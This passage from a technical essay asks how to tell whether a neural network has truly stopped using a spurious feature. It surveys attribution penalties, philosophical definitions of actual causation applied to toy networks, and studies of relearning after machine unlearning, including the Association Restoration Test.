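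Heat maps usually miss evidence that comes from a feature's absence. If a classifier treats a missing patch as evidence that a lesion is malignant, the pictures it classifies as malignant contain no patch to highlight. For the neuron max(0, 1 − W), integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the watermark a score of 0 on unmarked pictures, where the neuron is active, and −1 on marked ones, where it is inactive. Hesse and colleagues therefore compute attributions for a class on pictures of other classes and look for negative scores. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, note that excitation and suppression can come from the same spot in a picture, where a single net score could hide both.

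This gap allows a network to satisfy an attribution penalty while still relying completely on the feature. Suppose every benign training picture has a coloured patch (W = 1), no malignant one does (W = 0), and a classifier computes

benign score = 0.5

malignant score = 1 − W

The network answers "benign" whenever there is a patch and "malignant" whenever there isn't. But a penalty on the patch's contribution to the correct class is zero on every training picture, because the benign score does not depend on the patch and the malignant pictures have no patch. An attribution for the difference between the two scores, W − 0.5, would have shown that the network relies on the patch.

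Hesse and colleagues found something similar in trained networks. They added coloured patches to all the benign lesions in a balanced set of 1,168 training pictures and to none of the malignant ones. They trained one network with no penalty, a second with a penalty on the patch's attribution for the correct class, and a third with that penalty and another on the patch's attribution for the other class. The table gives averages over five runs, and its last column shows results on pictures that follow the training pattern.

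| Penalty | Accuracy with no patches | Accuracy with patches only on malignant lesions | Malignant lesions without patch | Malignant lesions with patch | Share of attribution inside patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 2% | 99% | 0% | 40% |
| Correct class | 77% | 41% | 88% | 17% | 8% |
| Both classes | 81% | 59% | 88% | 43% | 7% |

The network evidently still treated a patch as evidence against malignancy, even though the penalty on the correct class appeared to work by two common tests. The patch's share of the attribution fell from 40% to 8%, and accuracy without patches rose to 77%, close to the 81% of a network trained without any patches. But when the experimenters put patches on malignant lesions, the network recognised only 17% of them, compared with 88% without patches.

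Penalising both classes helped, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that it removed the bias, because accuracy without patches matched the 81% of the network trained on clean pictures. But some bias seems to remain, since adding a patch still reduced accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%. Some of this drop may have occurred because an unfamiliar object disturbs any network, an effect they could have measured by testing the network trained on clean pictures with patches added. They also chose the strength of each penalty by its accuracy on unbiased pictures, so the match at 81% is not independent evidence that the bias was removed.

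Accuracy without patches was even less informative when the patches followed the pattern in only half of the training pictures. It was 82% with no penalty and 83% with either penalty, but with the pattern reversed, the three networks scored 41%, 46% and 64%.

If training minimised an attribution score, a low score is weak evidence that the network has dropped the feature. The penalty removes the kinds of reliance that the score measures, but the ordinary loss still rewards any others that help predict the training labels. In the skin-lesion experiment, the two penalised networks had nearly the same share of attribution inside the patch (8% and 7%), but one recognised 17% of the patched malignant lesions and the other 43%. Fel and colleagues therefore test behaviour separately from the penalty.

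## The view that it is no longer an actual cause

Shapley values over ablations split the credit in Standby equally between the active neuron and the idle reserve. The actual-cause account considers only what brought about the answer on a particular picture. An actual cause is a cause of a particular event, as in "her smoking caused her cancer", rather than a general one, as in "smoking causes cancer". On this account, a network uses a feature or component on a picture if its value there is an actual cause of the answer. The network has stopped using it when its value is no longer an actual cause of the answer on any of the pictures in question.

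### Where simple dependence fails

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) takes up David Hume's remark that, without the cause, the effect would never have existed. Lewis called this relation causal dependence and held that it is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

A story about two children throwing rocks at a bottle shows why. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit the bottle together, and either alone would have broken it, the breaking is overdetermined. It depends on neither throw, because the other rock would have broken the bottle anyway. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw preempts Billy's. The breaking still depends on neither throw, though Suzy's rock clearly broke the bottle. Duplicate resembles the overdetermination case, and Standby the preemption case.

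Lewis dealt with preemption by defining a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates this with two assassins, the second of whom holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin's action, and the victim's death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already given up. No such chain leads from the second assassin to the death.

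To apply this to Standby, suppose a passes its value through a relay neuron m, so that m = a and the output is m + b. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vervoort and Nikolaev, 2025) reproduces the standard philosophical drawing of this arrangement. On a marked picture, m depends on a. The output depends on m, because if m failed while a stayed at 1, b would stay at 0 and the output would drop to 0. This chain from a through m to the output means that a is a cause. Without the relay there is no intermediate event, unless we count the signal travelling from a to the output as one.

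The chain is also missing when Billy's rock is already in the air. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) divide the story into moments and find that whether the bottle is broken at one moment does not depend on whether it was broken the moment before, because Billy's rock would have broken it anyway. Lewis declined to discuss overdetermination, saying he had no firm opinions about such cases, so his analysis leaves Duplicate undecided.

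### Three repairs

Halpern and Pearl published their first definition of an actual cause in 2001. It has three conditions, which apply to one input at a time:

1. The proposed cause, X = x, and the effect both occur.
2. In suitable circumstances, changing X would prevent the effect.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

X may stand for several variables at once. The versions of the definition differ over which circumstances are suitable.

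The original version lets us set other variables to values they did not have. If we imagine that Billy does not throw, the breaking depends on Suzy's throw. The same argument would make Billy's throw a cause, so there is a further condition. When the candidate cause X keeps its actual value in the imagined circumstances, the effect must still occur even if we return any of the variables we left alone to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy does. If we restore the actual fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, the bottle stays whole.

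This version turned out to count too many things as causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a prisoner who dies because C shoots him. A had loaded a gun for B, but B never fired. The original definition counts A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it lets us imagine that B fires and C does not. Muted has the same problem if we treat neuron a's outgoing weight as a variable w, so that the output is S + w·a. On a marked dog, S is 1 and w is 0. If we imagine S = 0 and w = 1, the output depends on a, so a disconnected neuron counts as a cause. A 2005 revision excludes such cases by requiring the effect to still occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. Setting S to 0 while w stays at 0 gives an output of 0, so a fails the test.

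Halpern's modified definition is simpler because we may freeze other variables only at their actual values. If we remove Suzy's throw and freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because no choice of variables to freeze makes the breaking depend on it. Halpern proves that anything that is a cause, or part of one, under this definition is also a cause under the earlier two.

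The NESS test comes from law. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* credits it to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on work by Hart and Honoré. Under the test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning some set of actual conditions guarantees the effect but would not without that condition. When the two rocks hit at the same time, each hit is sufficient alone, so each is a cause.

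The test depends on what "sufficient" means. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers Pamela, who is poisoned but dies of a gunshot. The poisoning seems to belong to a set of events sufficient for her death, so the test appears to make it a cause. In *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, Wright replies that the test requires causal sufficiency, which is more than a reliable connection between the conditions and the result. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) makes this precise by applying the test to one equation at a time and requiring an unbroken chain of steps. The poison never took effect, so no such chain connects it to her death.

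### The three networks on a marked picture

Suppose the network answers "dog" when its output is at least 1, and we want the causes of that answer when W = 1.

In Duplicate, a and b are both 1. Under the original definition we may set b to 0. The output is then min(1, 1 + 0) = 1 with a at 1, and min(1, 0 + 0) = 0 with a at 0, so a is a cause. The same argument works for b. NESS gives the same result, because a = 1 and b = 1 each guarantee an output of 1. Under the modified definition we may not set b to 0, since its actual value is 1. Setting a alone to 0 gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so a is not a cause. Setting both to 0 changes the output, but changing either one alone does not, so a and b are jointly the cause and each is part of it.

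In Standby, a is 1 and b is 0. Under the modified definition, we freeze b at 0 and set a to 0. The output falls to 0 + 0 = 0, so a is a cause. This is the same calculation that gave a its direct effect of 1. Changing b to 1, its only other value, would raise the output to 2 and leave the answer at "dog", so b is not a cause. The original definition gives the same results, since it also allows us to hold b at 0. Under NESS, a = 1 is again sufficient alone, and no sufficient set needs b = 0.

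| Candidate cause | Original definition | NESS | Modified definition | All three, after deleting a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a in Duplicate | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Deleted |
| b in Duplicate | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| a in Standby | Cause | Cause | Cause | Deleted |
| b in Standby | No | No | No | Cause |
| a in Muted | No | No | No | Deleted |
| W in Duplicate or Standby | Cause | Cause | Cause | Cause |

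The last column shows the result when an engineer fixes a at 0, so only b determines the answer. Neuron a is no longer used in either network, but every marked picture still gets the answer "dog" because of its watermark. An owner who had identified a as the watermark neuron and checked only that a no longer caused anything would wrongly conclude that the network had dropped the feature.

These results depend on how we describe the effect. If the effect is an output of exactly 1, then b = 0 is a cause in Standby, because b = 1 would have made the output 2. Similarly, in Halpern and Pearl's model of heavy April rain that delays a forest fire from May to June, the rain is a cause of the June fire but not of there being a fire. A watermark could also cause a score of 0.9 without causing the label "dog".

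A number can express how far a cause shares its role with others. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, describe an earlier proposal by Chockler and Halpern to define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the number of other variables whose values we must change before the effect depends on this one. In Duplicate we must change one, so a and b each get 1/2. In Standby we only freeze b, so a gets 1, and b gets 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros gave the same four numbers.

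### Chains of causes inside a network

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research on the inner workings of networks inherits these problems because most of its methods test for simple dependence. One problem concerns chains of dependence. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder and the survival depends on the ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Lewis's definition implies that the boulder caused the survival, which seems odd.

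The network whose output is S + a − b, where a and b both copy W, has the same structure. On a marked dog, the mark sets both a and b to 1. If a had been 0 while b stayed at 1, the output would have been 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, so the answer "dog" depends on a. But the answer would also be "dog" without the mark, because the mark creates a threat to the answer through b and removes it through a.

Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, causation is not always transitive. They describe a patient who will get a dose of medicine on Tuesday only if he does not get one on Monday, and who would die of two doses. Monday's dose causes the absence of a dose on Tuesday, which causes the patient to be alive, but Monday's dose does not cause him to be alive.

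But this does not settle the case of S + a − b. If we freeze b at 1 and remove the mark, a becomes 0 and the output drops to 0, so the mark is a cause of "dog" under the modified definition. Halpern discusses a story with the same structure, in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The bodyguard's action is a cause of survival under all three versions of the definition, which Halpern acknowledges is counterintuitive.

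Halpern's solution is to rank circumstances by how normal they are, an idea he developed in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), and to ignore those less normal than the actual ones. An unmarked picture with b at 1 never occurs in S + a − b without intervention, so the mark would no longer be a cause. But this rule seems to cause trouble for Standby under the modified definition, where neuron a counts as a cause because of what happens when W is 1 and both neurons are 0. That state never occurs without intervention either. The original definition avoids this problem because it also lets us set W to 0, and an unmarked picture with both neurons at 0 is normal.

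Mueller argues that a link in a circuit, which is a diagram of the components responsible for some behaviour, describes only the relation between the two components it joins. If A affects B and B affects the output, A may still have little effect on the output. An exception is when B is a bottleneck through which all of A's effects must pass and A can set B to any of its possible values. Whole layers may be bottlenecks, but single neurons usually are not.

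Requiring every component to affect the output can leave a circuit incomplete. Mueller re-examined a circuit that a small language model, Pythia 70M, uses to continue numbered lists. One element, which promoted the next number, seemed to have no inputs. Measuring effects on that element instead of on the final answer revealed a chain in which detectors of particular numbers fed detectors of number sequences, which fed detectors of increasing sequences. The model was using these earlier components locally, but the original search had left them out.

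### Redundant causes in trained networks

Mueller also points out that single ablations miss redundant causes, as they do in Duplicate. With preemption, Mueller expects an experimenter to find the active component by ablating it, and to find the reserve only after that. This works if the reserve replaces only part of the lost contribution, as backup heads in language models often do. A perfect reserve like Standby's replaces all of it, so ablating the active neuron doesn't change the output, and the experimenter misses that neuron too.

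Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active (a negative intervention) and giving it a high activation when it is inactive (a positive intervention). A component counts if either intervention affects the behaviour in the expected direction. On an unmarked picture, setting a or b to 1 produces "dog" in both Duplicate and Standby, so the test finds Standby's reserve, which denoising misses because b is also 0 in the marked run. But the test doesn't distinguish the reserve from the active neuron. It finds components that could cause the answer, and identifying which one did so on a particular picture still requires a definition of actual cause.

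Mueller considers the objection that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many to search. He replies that networks may encode some kinds of feature more redundantly than others, so the omissions would be systematic. The watermark's owner might therefore conclude that the network had dropped it when it was stored redundantly. Another objection is that networks have continuous outputs, in which partial causes show up as small effects. Mueller answers that several components together may still produce nearly the same effect as each does alone, and that researchers usually apply a cutoff to their measurements, which makes the result yes-or-no again.

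He also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown true overdetermination in a large language model, although preemption and general redundancy were well documented. Components often add to one another's effects, and when they do, removing any one of them makes a measurable difference.

Yavuz's 2026 experiment on smaller language models comes close to filling this gap. In more than half of the cases where changing 12 neurons reversed a model's preference, changing either of two separate subsets of those neurons was enough to reverse it. With all 12 neurons changed, the reversed answer was therefore overdetermined, much as in Duplicate. But these subsets did not overdetermine the normal answer, because changing either one was enough to lose it. The experiment shows that trained language models can have this structure in a state created by an experimenter, which is a weaker result than finding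 it in ordinary use.

### Choosing the inputs and the variables

A neuron's value may be an actual cause on one picture but not on another. On an unmarked picture, Standby's output is 0, and setting b to 1 would raise the output to 1. So b = 0 is a cause of the answer "not dog" on that picture, although b was not a cause of "dog" on marked pictures. Likewise, the silence of any neuron that could have changed the answer by switching on is a cause of that answer, even if the neuron is unrelated to the watermark.

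Halpern and Pearl illustrate this problem with a doctor who forgets to treat a patient. Ninety-nine other doctors in the hospital did not treat the patient either, and their inaction also becomes a cause if the model includes a variable for each of them. The owner of a classifier could avoid such results by considering only the values each neuron has for real pictures. Since b is 0 for all of those pictures, b would not count as a cause until someone deleted a.

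The choice of variables can also change what counts as a cause. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match could each have started, by adding variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. The same change to Duplicate gives

p = a(1 − b), q = b(1 − a), r = ab, output = p + q + r

Each pair of values of a and b gives the same output as before. On a marked picture, p and q are 0 and r is 1. If we freeze q at 0 and set a to 0, then p, r and the output are all 0. Under the modified definition, a is now a cause by itself, where before it was only part of one.

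Halpern regards this as an advantage, because someone who includes these variables presumably cares how the fire started. For a neural network, the weights determine the equations, which removes much of the freedom that a historian or a lawyer would have. But the owner must still decide whether to treat neurons, directions or whole layers as the variables. If we treat a and b in Duplicate as a single variable, that variable is a cause, and the question of joint causes does not arise.

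There is also no agreed definition of causation to settle the matter when these choices lead to different answers. Vervoort and Nikolaev quote the philosophers Paul and Hall, who surveyed the literature and concluded that the prospects for a simple, unified theory of causation "are dim". Vervoort and Nikolaev are more hopeful and propose a definition that agrees with common intuitions about the 25 diagrams they studied.

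### Computing actual causes

Even with a definition and a set of variables, finding the causes takes a lot of computation. Under the modified definition, it is easy to check whether freezing a given set of variables makes the answer depend on X, but the number of sets doubles with every variable added. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause is NP-complete, so all known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case.

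Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, note that earlier exact programs worked only for yes-or-no variables with known equations and usually found just one cause. Their method is faster but isn't guaranteed to find every cause. It tries changes to a few variables at a time, keeps the most promising combinations and extends those. It can handle models with random elements and variables with more than two values, but the values must be discrete. Users must also supply a measure of how close each change comes to preventing the effect. A classifier's score is an obvious choice, but it doesn't help guide the search in Duplicate, where changing one neuron leaves the score at exactly 1.

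*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* describes an exact method for finding which input features caused a network's prediction. In its example, a network rates a loan applicant's risk at 0.66, above the cutoff of 0.5, from five yes-or-no facts such as high income and high expenses. Equations describe how these facts influence one another. The method picks some facts to change, without yet deciding which of the others to freeze, and calculates the lowest and highest scores that any choice could produce. If both scores are on the same side of the cutoff, all those choices give the same result and don't need to be checked separately. Otherwise, the method decides whether to freeze one more fact and repeats the calculation.

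This method found every minimal cause in models with up to 28 variables, within three minutes per case. With 30 variables, it finished about two thirds of the cases in that time. More than one minimal cause existed in 68.7% of cases, so a program that stops at the first cause could report the animal's shape and omit the watermark. Given a suitable list of yes-or-no features, an owner could use the method to check whether the watermark caused a prediction. The method does not look for causes among the network's own neurons, which are far more numerous and have continuous values.

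Urbaniak and colleagues replace the exhaustive search with random sampling. They illustrate the problem with a bank that checks men's credit scores and rejects everyone else without a check. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank would also have rejected her if she had been a man with bad credit or a woman with good credit. But if we hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check, she would have got the loan as a man, so her sex, not her credit, is the actual cause.

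Their method repeatedly selects at random which variables to freeze and what to change, then averages the results into a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause. The method also works with continuous variables, and they applied it to a property-valuation model trained on millions of data points.

Sampling can miss causes that only a few choices of which neurons to freeze would reveal. Suppose Standby had 20 reserve neurons, each of which would switch on if a failed. Changing a would affect the answer only if all 20 were frozen at 0. A program that froze each one with probability one half would freeze all 20 about once in a million tries. Freezing every neuron except a would reveal the cause immediately, but this method fails for any neuron that acts on the output only through other neurons, because freezing those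 would block its influence.

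## The view that a dropped feature cannot easily be restored

Neuron a has no effect on Muted's answers, but changing its one outgoing weight would be enough for the watermark to affect them again. On the restoration account, this change is so small that Muted has not dropped the watermark. A glass is fragile before anyone hits it, and a network may similarly be disposed to respond to a feature that does not currently affect its answers.

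Researchers make a similar distinction in machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained network forget particular data or abilities. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines deletion as forgetting in which no layer of the network still represents the forgotten thing, and suppression as forgetting in which intermediate layers still represent it but it no longer shows in the output. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, some methods aim only for suppression because full removal is hard to achieve and harder to guarantee.

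### Fine-tuning that covers an ability

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of suppression. Jain and colleagues trained a small language model on artificial strings, mostly to count the letter A, and then fine-tuned it to count the letter B. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more B than A, so the model could keep counting As and add one. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

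The fine-tuned model stopped giving the number of As, but a linear probe could still read that number from its activations. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues also tried "reverse fine-tuning", training the model on its original task again. It counted As perfectly after about 3,000 steps, whereas a model that had first learned to count Bs needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. This difference is fairly modest, but the old ability returned faster, within 100 to 1,000 steps, when the original training had included plenty of Bs.

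They repeated the experiment with models that write children's stories, fine-tuning the models to stop producing plot twists. One method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a control model whose original training data contained no twists. They then trained all the models to write twists.

| Model | At the start | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
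|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists trained away, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists trained away, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in original training | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The three models behaved alike at the start and ended up close together, but the two that had once written twists reached that point sooner. The percentages are rough. Nearly all the published ones are multiples of 1/16, so each may come from as few as 16 stories.

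A simple calculation shows why a leftover representation speeds up relearning. Suppose the output is S + vuW, where u is the strength with which a neuron encodes the watermark and v is the neuron's outgoing weight, currently 0. If the output on a marked picture is too low by e, one small training step of size η raises v by ηeu. It leaves u unchanged, because the gradient for u is proportional to v. The output on that picture therefore rises by

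ηeu²

A network that still encodes the mark at full strength (u = 1) starts to relearn 100 times faster than one with a trace of it (u = 0.1).

### Relearning after unlearning

Later work found the same pattern in larger language models. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) made a model with 6 billion parameters forget 100 batches of text, one after another, by training it to predict them badly. Its accuracy on this text fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, but brief fine-tuning on the same text raised it to 80.0%. With a higher learning rate the forgetting lasted, and accuracy after relearning was only 2.1%. But this procedure had ruined the model, since accuracy on text it was supposed to remember had also fallen, from 65.5% to 1.8%.

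*Erase or Hide?* (2025) attributes shallow forgetting to neurons that learn to suppress the display of knowledge. These neurons resemble the wrappers described by Jain and colleagues. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can bring back forgotten text, even when the data does not include that text.

Fine-tuning on the forgotten text itself is a poor test, because it may teach the text again instead of revealing what the model retained. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of historical events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on 628 of them, and tested it on another 157. Anything it recovered about those 157 must have remained in its weights.

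For facts learned in the original training, the models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. The questions were multiple-choice and the ratio does not subtract lucky guesses, so it overstates how much knowledge survived. But guessing can't explain why accuracy returned close to its original level.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that two networks can behave almost identically and still differ in how easily an ability returns. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities in both languages until their outputs nearly matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained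 to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

Neither copy's output shows any knowledge of Korean, so the output account can't distinguish the two. Under the restoration account, only the second copy lacks that knowledge.

### Retraining only the last layer

Retraining only the last layer of an image classifier can reduce its reliance on a spurious feature with little compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) start with a network trained in the usual way on skewed data. They replace its last layer with a new one, which they fit to the frozen activations by logistic regression, using a small set of images in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common.

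Retraining the last layer works if the earlier layers have already learned the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this on the Waterbirds dataset, where most landbirds appear on land and most waterbirds on water. An ordinary network classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly, and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. In their main comparison, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%.

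The earlier layers do not change, so they still encode the background. If the new last layer gives the background no weight, the result is a real version of Muted. If it gives the background a little weight, the network still uses it slightly. Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish these cases.

### The Association Restoration Test

In *Association Restoration Test*, Lu and Ji (2026) propose a way to tell them apart. They strengthen whatever trace of the spurious feature remains just before the last layer, then check whether the network's own last layer produces the old mistakes again.

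The test first finds a direction for the background within each class, say landbirds. Let h be a picture's activations before the last layer, which are 2,048 numbers, and let μ be the average of h over all landbirds. The test computes

h̃ = (I − ρP)(h − μ)

where P projects onto the direction in which the averages of the classes differ. With ρ = 0.5, this removes half of the component along that direction, so that the test doesn't mistake the difference between landbirds and waterbirds for a difference in background. The background direction u is the average of h̃ for landbirds on water minus its average for landbirds on land, scaled to length 1.

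A filter then discards unreliable directions. If the two groups' positions along u have averages s₁ and s₂ and variances v₁ and v₂, their separation is

T = |s₂ − s₁| / √((v₁ + v₂)/2)

The test uses a direction only if T is above 0.5 and each group has at least 20 examples.

Finally, the test takes new pictures and amplifies the component of each one along u:

h′ = h + β[u·(h − μ)]u

At the standard strength, β = 2, each picture is three times as far from the class average along u as before. The original last layer then classifies h′. Lu and Ji record how much worst-group accuracy falls and how much the shortcut errors rise. A shortcut error is a mistake that follows the spurious feature, such as calling a landbird on water a waterbird. They count shortcut errors as a share of the pictures in which label and feature don't match.

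They used three datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA (where the label is blond hair and the spurious feature is sex) and SpuCoDogs (where small dogs are mostly indoors and big dogs mostly outdoors). They tested ordinary training, last-layer retraining and balanced retraining, which trains the whole network on balanced groups. They also adapted four unlearning methods to make the spurious feature less predictable within each class. The names of these adapted methods begin with "A-" below.

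Before the test, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 11.8% with ordinary training and 81.3% with last-layer retraining. The first figure is far below the 74.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with the same type of network, so Lu and Ji started from an unusually poor classifier.

Probe accuracy barely changed despite the improvement. Within each class of Waterbirds, a linear probe for the background was 85.0% accurate on the ordinary network and averaged 84.6% across the repaired ones, excluding balanced retraining. The corresponding figures were 77.6% and 77.4% on CelebA, and 95.1% and 95.2% on SpuCoDogs.

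Amplification produced much larger differences. Each cell below shows worst-group accuracy before the test, then the drop in that accuracy and the rise in shortcut errors, both in percentage points.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.8%; 7.3; 35.9 | 36.7%; 22.8; 17.2 | 33.4%; 31.4; 32.0 |
| Balanced retraining | 50.3%; 3.0; −7.0 | 80.6%; 2.7; 9.8 | 77.4%; 2.2; −10.0 |
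| Last-layer retraining | 81.3%; 9.2; 38.2 | 81.7%; 24.5; 15.6 | 86.0%; 11.4; 15.6 |
| A-NegGrad+ | 38.9%; 28.2; 37.0 | 81.8%; 35.7; 19.0 | 70.6%; 36.2; 34.4 |
| A-SCRUB | 28.3%; 19.9; 38.4 | 57.2%; 32.8; 19.8 | 55.8%; 45.8; 44.4 |
| A-SalUn | 20.6%; 12.8; 39.4 | 82.8%; 28.9; 17.7 | 68.0%; 44.4; 40.3 |
| A-SSD | 36.8%; 20.1; 42.6 | 81.1%; 47.8; 21.4 | 64.6%; 21.0; 20.5 |

The clearest evidence comes from CelebA, where balanced retraining and A-SalUn initially had similar worst-group accuracies of 80.6% and 82.8%. Amplification lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for balanced retraining and 28.9 points for A-SalUn. The drops on Waterbirds are harder to compare because the ordinary network, which lost only 7.3 points, could have lost at most 11.8. Its shortcut errors rose by 35.9 points.

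The Waterbirds figures for last-layer retraining can't all be right. With only two labels, every mistake on a mismatched picture is a shortcut error. These errors began at 17.2%, so a rise of 38.2 points takes them to 55.4%, and the network can get at most 44.6% of the mismatched pictures right. Accuracy on the worst group can't be higher than that, yet a fall of 9.2 points from 81.3% would leave that accuracy at 72.1%. Lu and Ji describe last-layer retraining as often less vulnerable than the unlearning methods. The fall in accuracy supports this on Waterbirds, but the rise in errors suggests the method is about as vulnerable as they are.

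In another experiment, closer to the watermark case, they added date stamps to pictures of skin lesions, more often to melanomas than to other lesions. Amplifying the stamp's direction lowered worst-group accuracy by 31.8 points after last-layer retraining and by 17.9 points after A-SSD, but it remained largely stable after balanced retraining.

### What amplification measures

The last layer is linear, so we can work out exactly what the test does to a score. If w is the layer's list of weights for that score, amplification changes the score by

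β[u·(h − μ)](w·u)

This is non-zero only if w·u is non-zero, which means that the last layer already responds to the direction. Suppose a positive score means "landbird". A landbird on water scores 0.7, its component along u is 1, and w·u is −0.8. With β = 2 the score drops by 1.6 to −0.9, and the answer changes to "waterbird". The background was already lowering the score by 0.8 before it was amplified. A large effect in this test therefore shows that the feature already had an influence, but one too weak to change the answer. That influence would also count as use under the removal account, which does not depend on what the network might do later.

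The size of the effect also depends on choices that have little to do with the network. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell by an average of 4.2 points at β = 0.25 and 32.2 at β = 2. The larger value triples a picture's distance from the class average, which may produce activations that no real picture would. The test also uses each picture's true label, which the network doesn't have, to choose μ and u. When Lu and Ji used the predicted label instead, the average fall shrank from 16.5 points to 13.2 on Waterbirds and from 28.3 to 18.5 on SpuCoDogs.

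Removing more of the difference between the classes had an even larger effect. On CelebA, the average fall was 38.7 points at ρ = 0 and 1.9 at ρ = 1. One explanation is that much of the damage comes from distorting the core feature. Another is that the classes differ partly in the spurious feature, so ρ = 1 removes what the test is meant to detect. Lu and Ji have some evidence against the first explanation. On Waterbirds, amplifying the label direction lowered worst-group accuracy by 18.0 points but raised shortcut errors by only 2.5, while amplifying the background direction raised them by 35.5.

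They also amplified random directions, which had almost no effect. This shows that not every change to the activations does the same damage. The comparison is weak, though, because a random direction among 2,048 dimensions usually captures very little of the variation between pictures.

### Restoration tests can disagree

Muted shows that a feature can pass one restoration test and fail another. Write its output as S + va, with v = 0.

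| Change to Muted | Result | Does the watermark affect the output again? |
|---|---|---|
| Triple a | Output stays S | No |
| Retrain v on the 80/20 pictures | v stays 0 | No |
| Retrain v on pictures labelled by the watermark alone | v rises | Yes |
| Set v to 1 | Output becomes S + a | Yes |

Tripling a does not change the output, which multiplies a by 0. Retraining on the 80/20 pictures also fails, because S already gives the right answer for every picture, so training that minimises the squared error has no error to correct. When the labels follow the watermark instead, the output is too low on every marked cat, so training raises v. An owner who ran only the Association Restoration Test would conclude that the feature was gone, although changing one weight restores it. Lu and Ji warn that other interventions may recover an association that theirs does not.

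*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports something similar in small trained networks that compressed 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructed them. The output for one feature, B, was max(0, s + k), where s is a signal from the compressed numbers and k is a constant. Samanta and colleagues retrained the output weights and constants to silence B while keeping the compression fixed. The AUROC for detecting B from this output dropped to 0.505, close to guessing. Restoring only the old value of k raised it to 0.815.

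They then tried replacing max(0, s + k) with the absolute value of s + k. This also made the silent output larger, but the AUROC was 0.159, far worse than guessing. The network now responded more strongly to another feature, A, which it represented in the opposite direction to B. This change would have passed a test of only whether the output had come back.

Restoring k worked much less well in a deeper network, where the AUROC reached only 0.538. It also failed when the compression could change during retraining (0.501). In that case a linear probe could no longer detect B either, but a more flexible one still could, with an AUROC of 0.722. Most of the loss came from training the other 15 outputs, because B interfered with their reconstruction. This training shrank B's representation from a length of 0.2 to 0.0025. When the experimenters set B to zero in the training inputs, so that it no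 longer interfered, the length did not change.

### How easy is too easy

Almost any network can learn to respond to a watermark with enough training. So the account needs a limit on how much training counts as a small change, and Deeb and Roger point out that relearning time has no reliable baseline. The kind of data matters as well as the amount. Xu and colleagues found one unlearning method whose effects seemed permanent, because fine-tuning on unrelated text raised accuracy on the forgotten text only from 27.8% to 31.5%. In their main experiments, though, a tenth of the forgotten text was enough to restore performance.

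One solution is to compare the network with one that never depended on the feature. If both take equally long to learn it, the earlier training left nothing useful behind. Jain and colleagues used such a control for plot twists. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a network trained from scratch on balanced pictures would be a suitable control.

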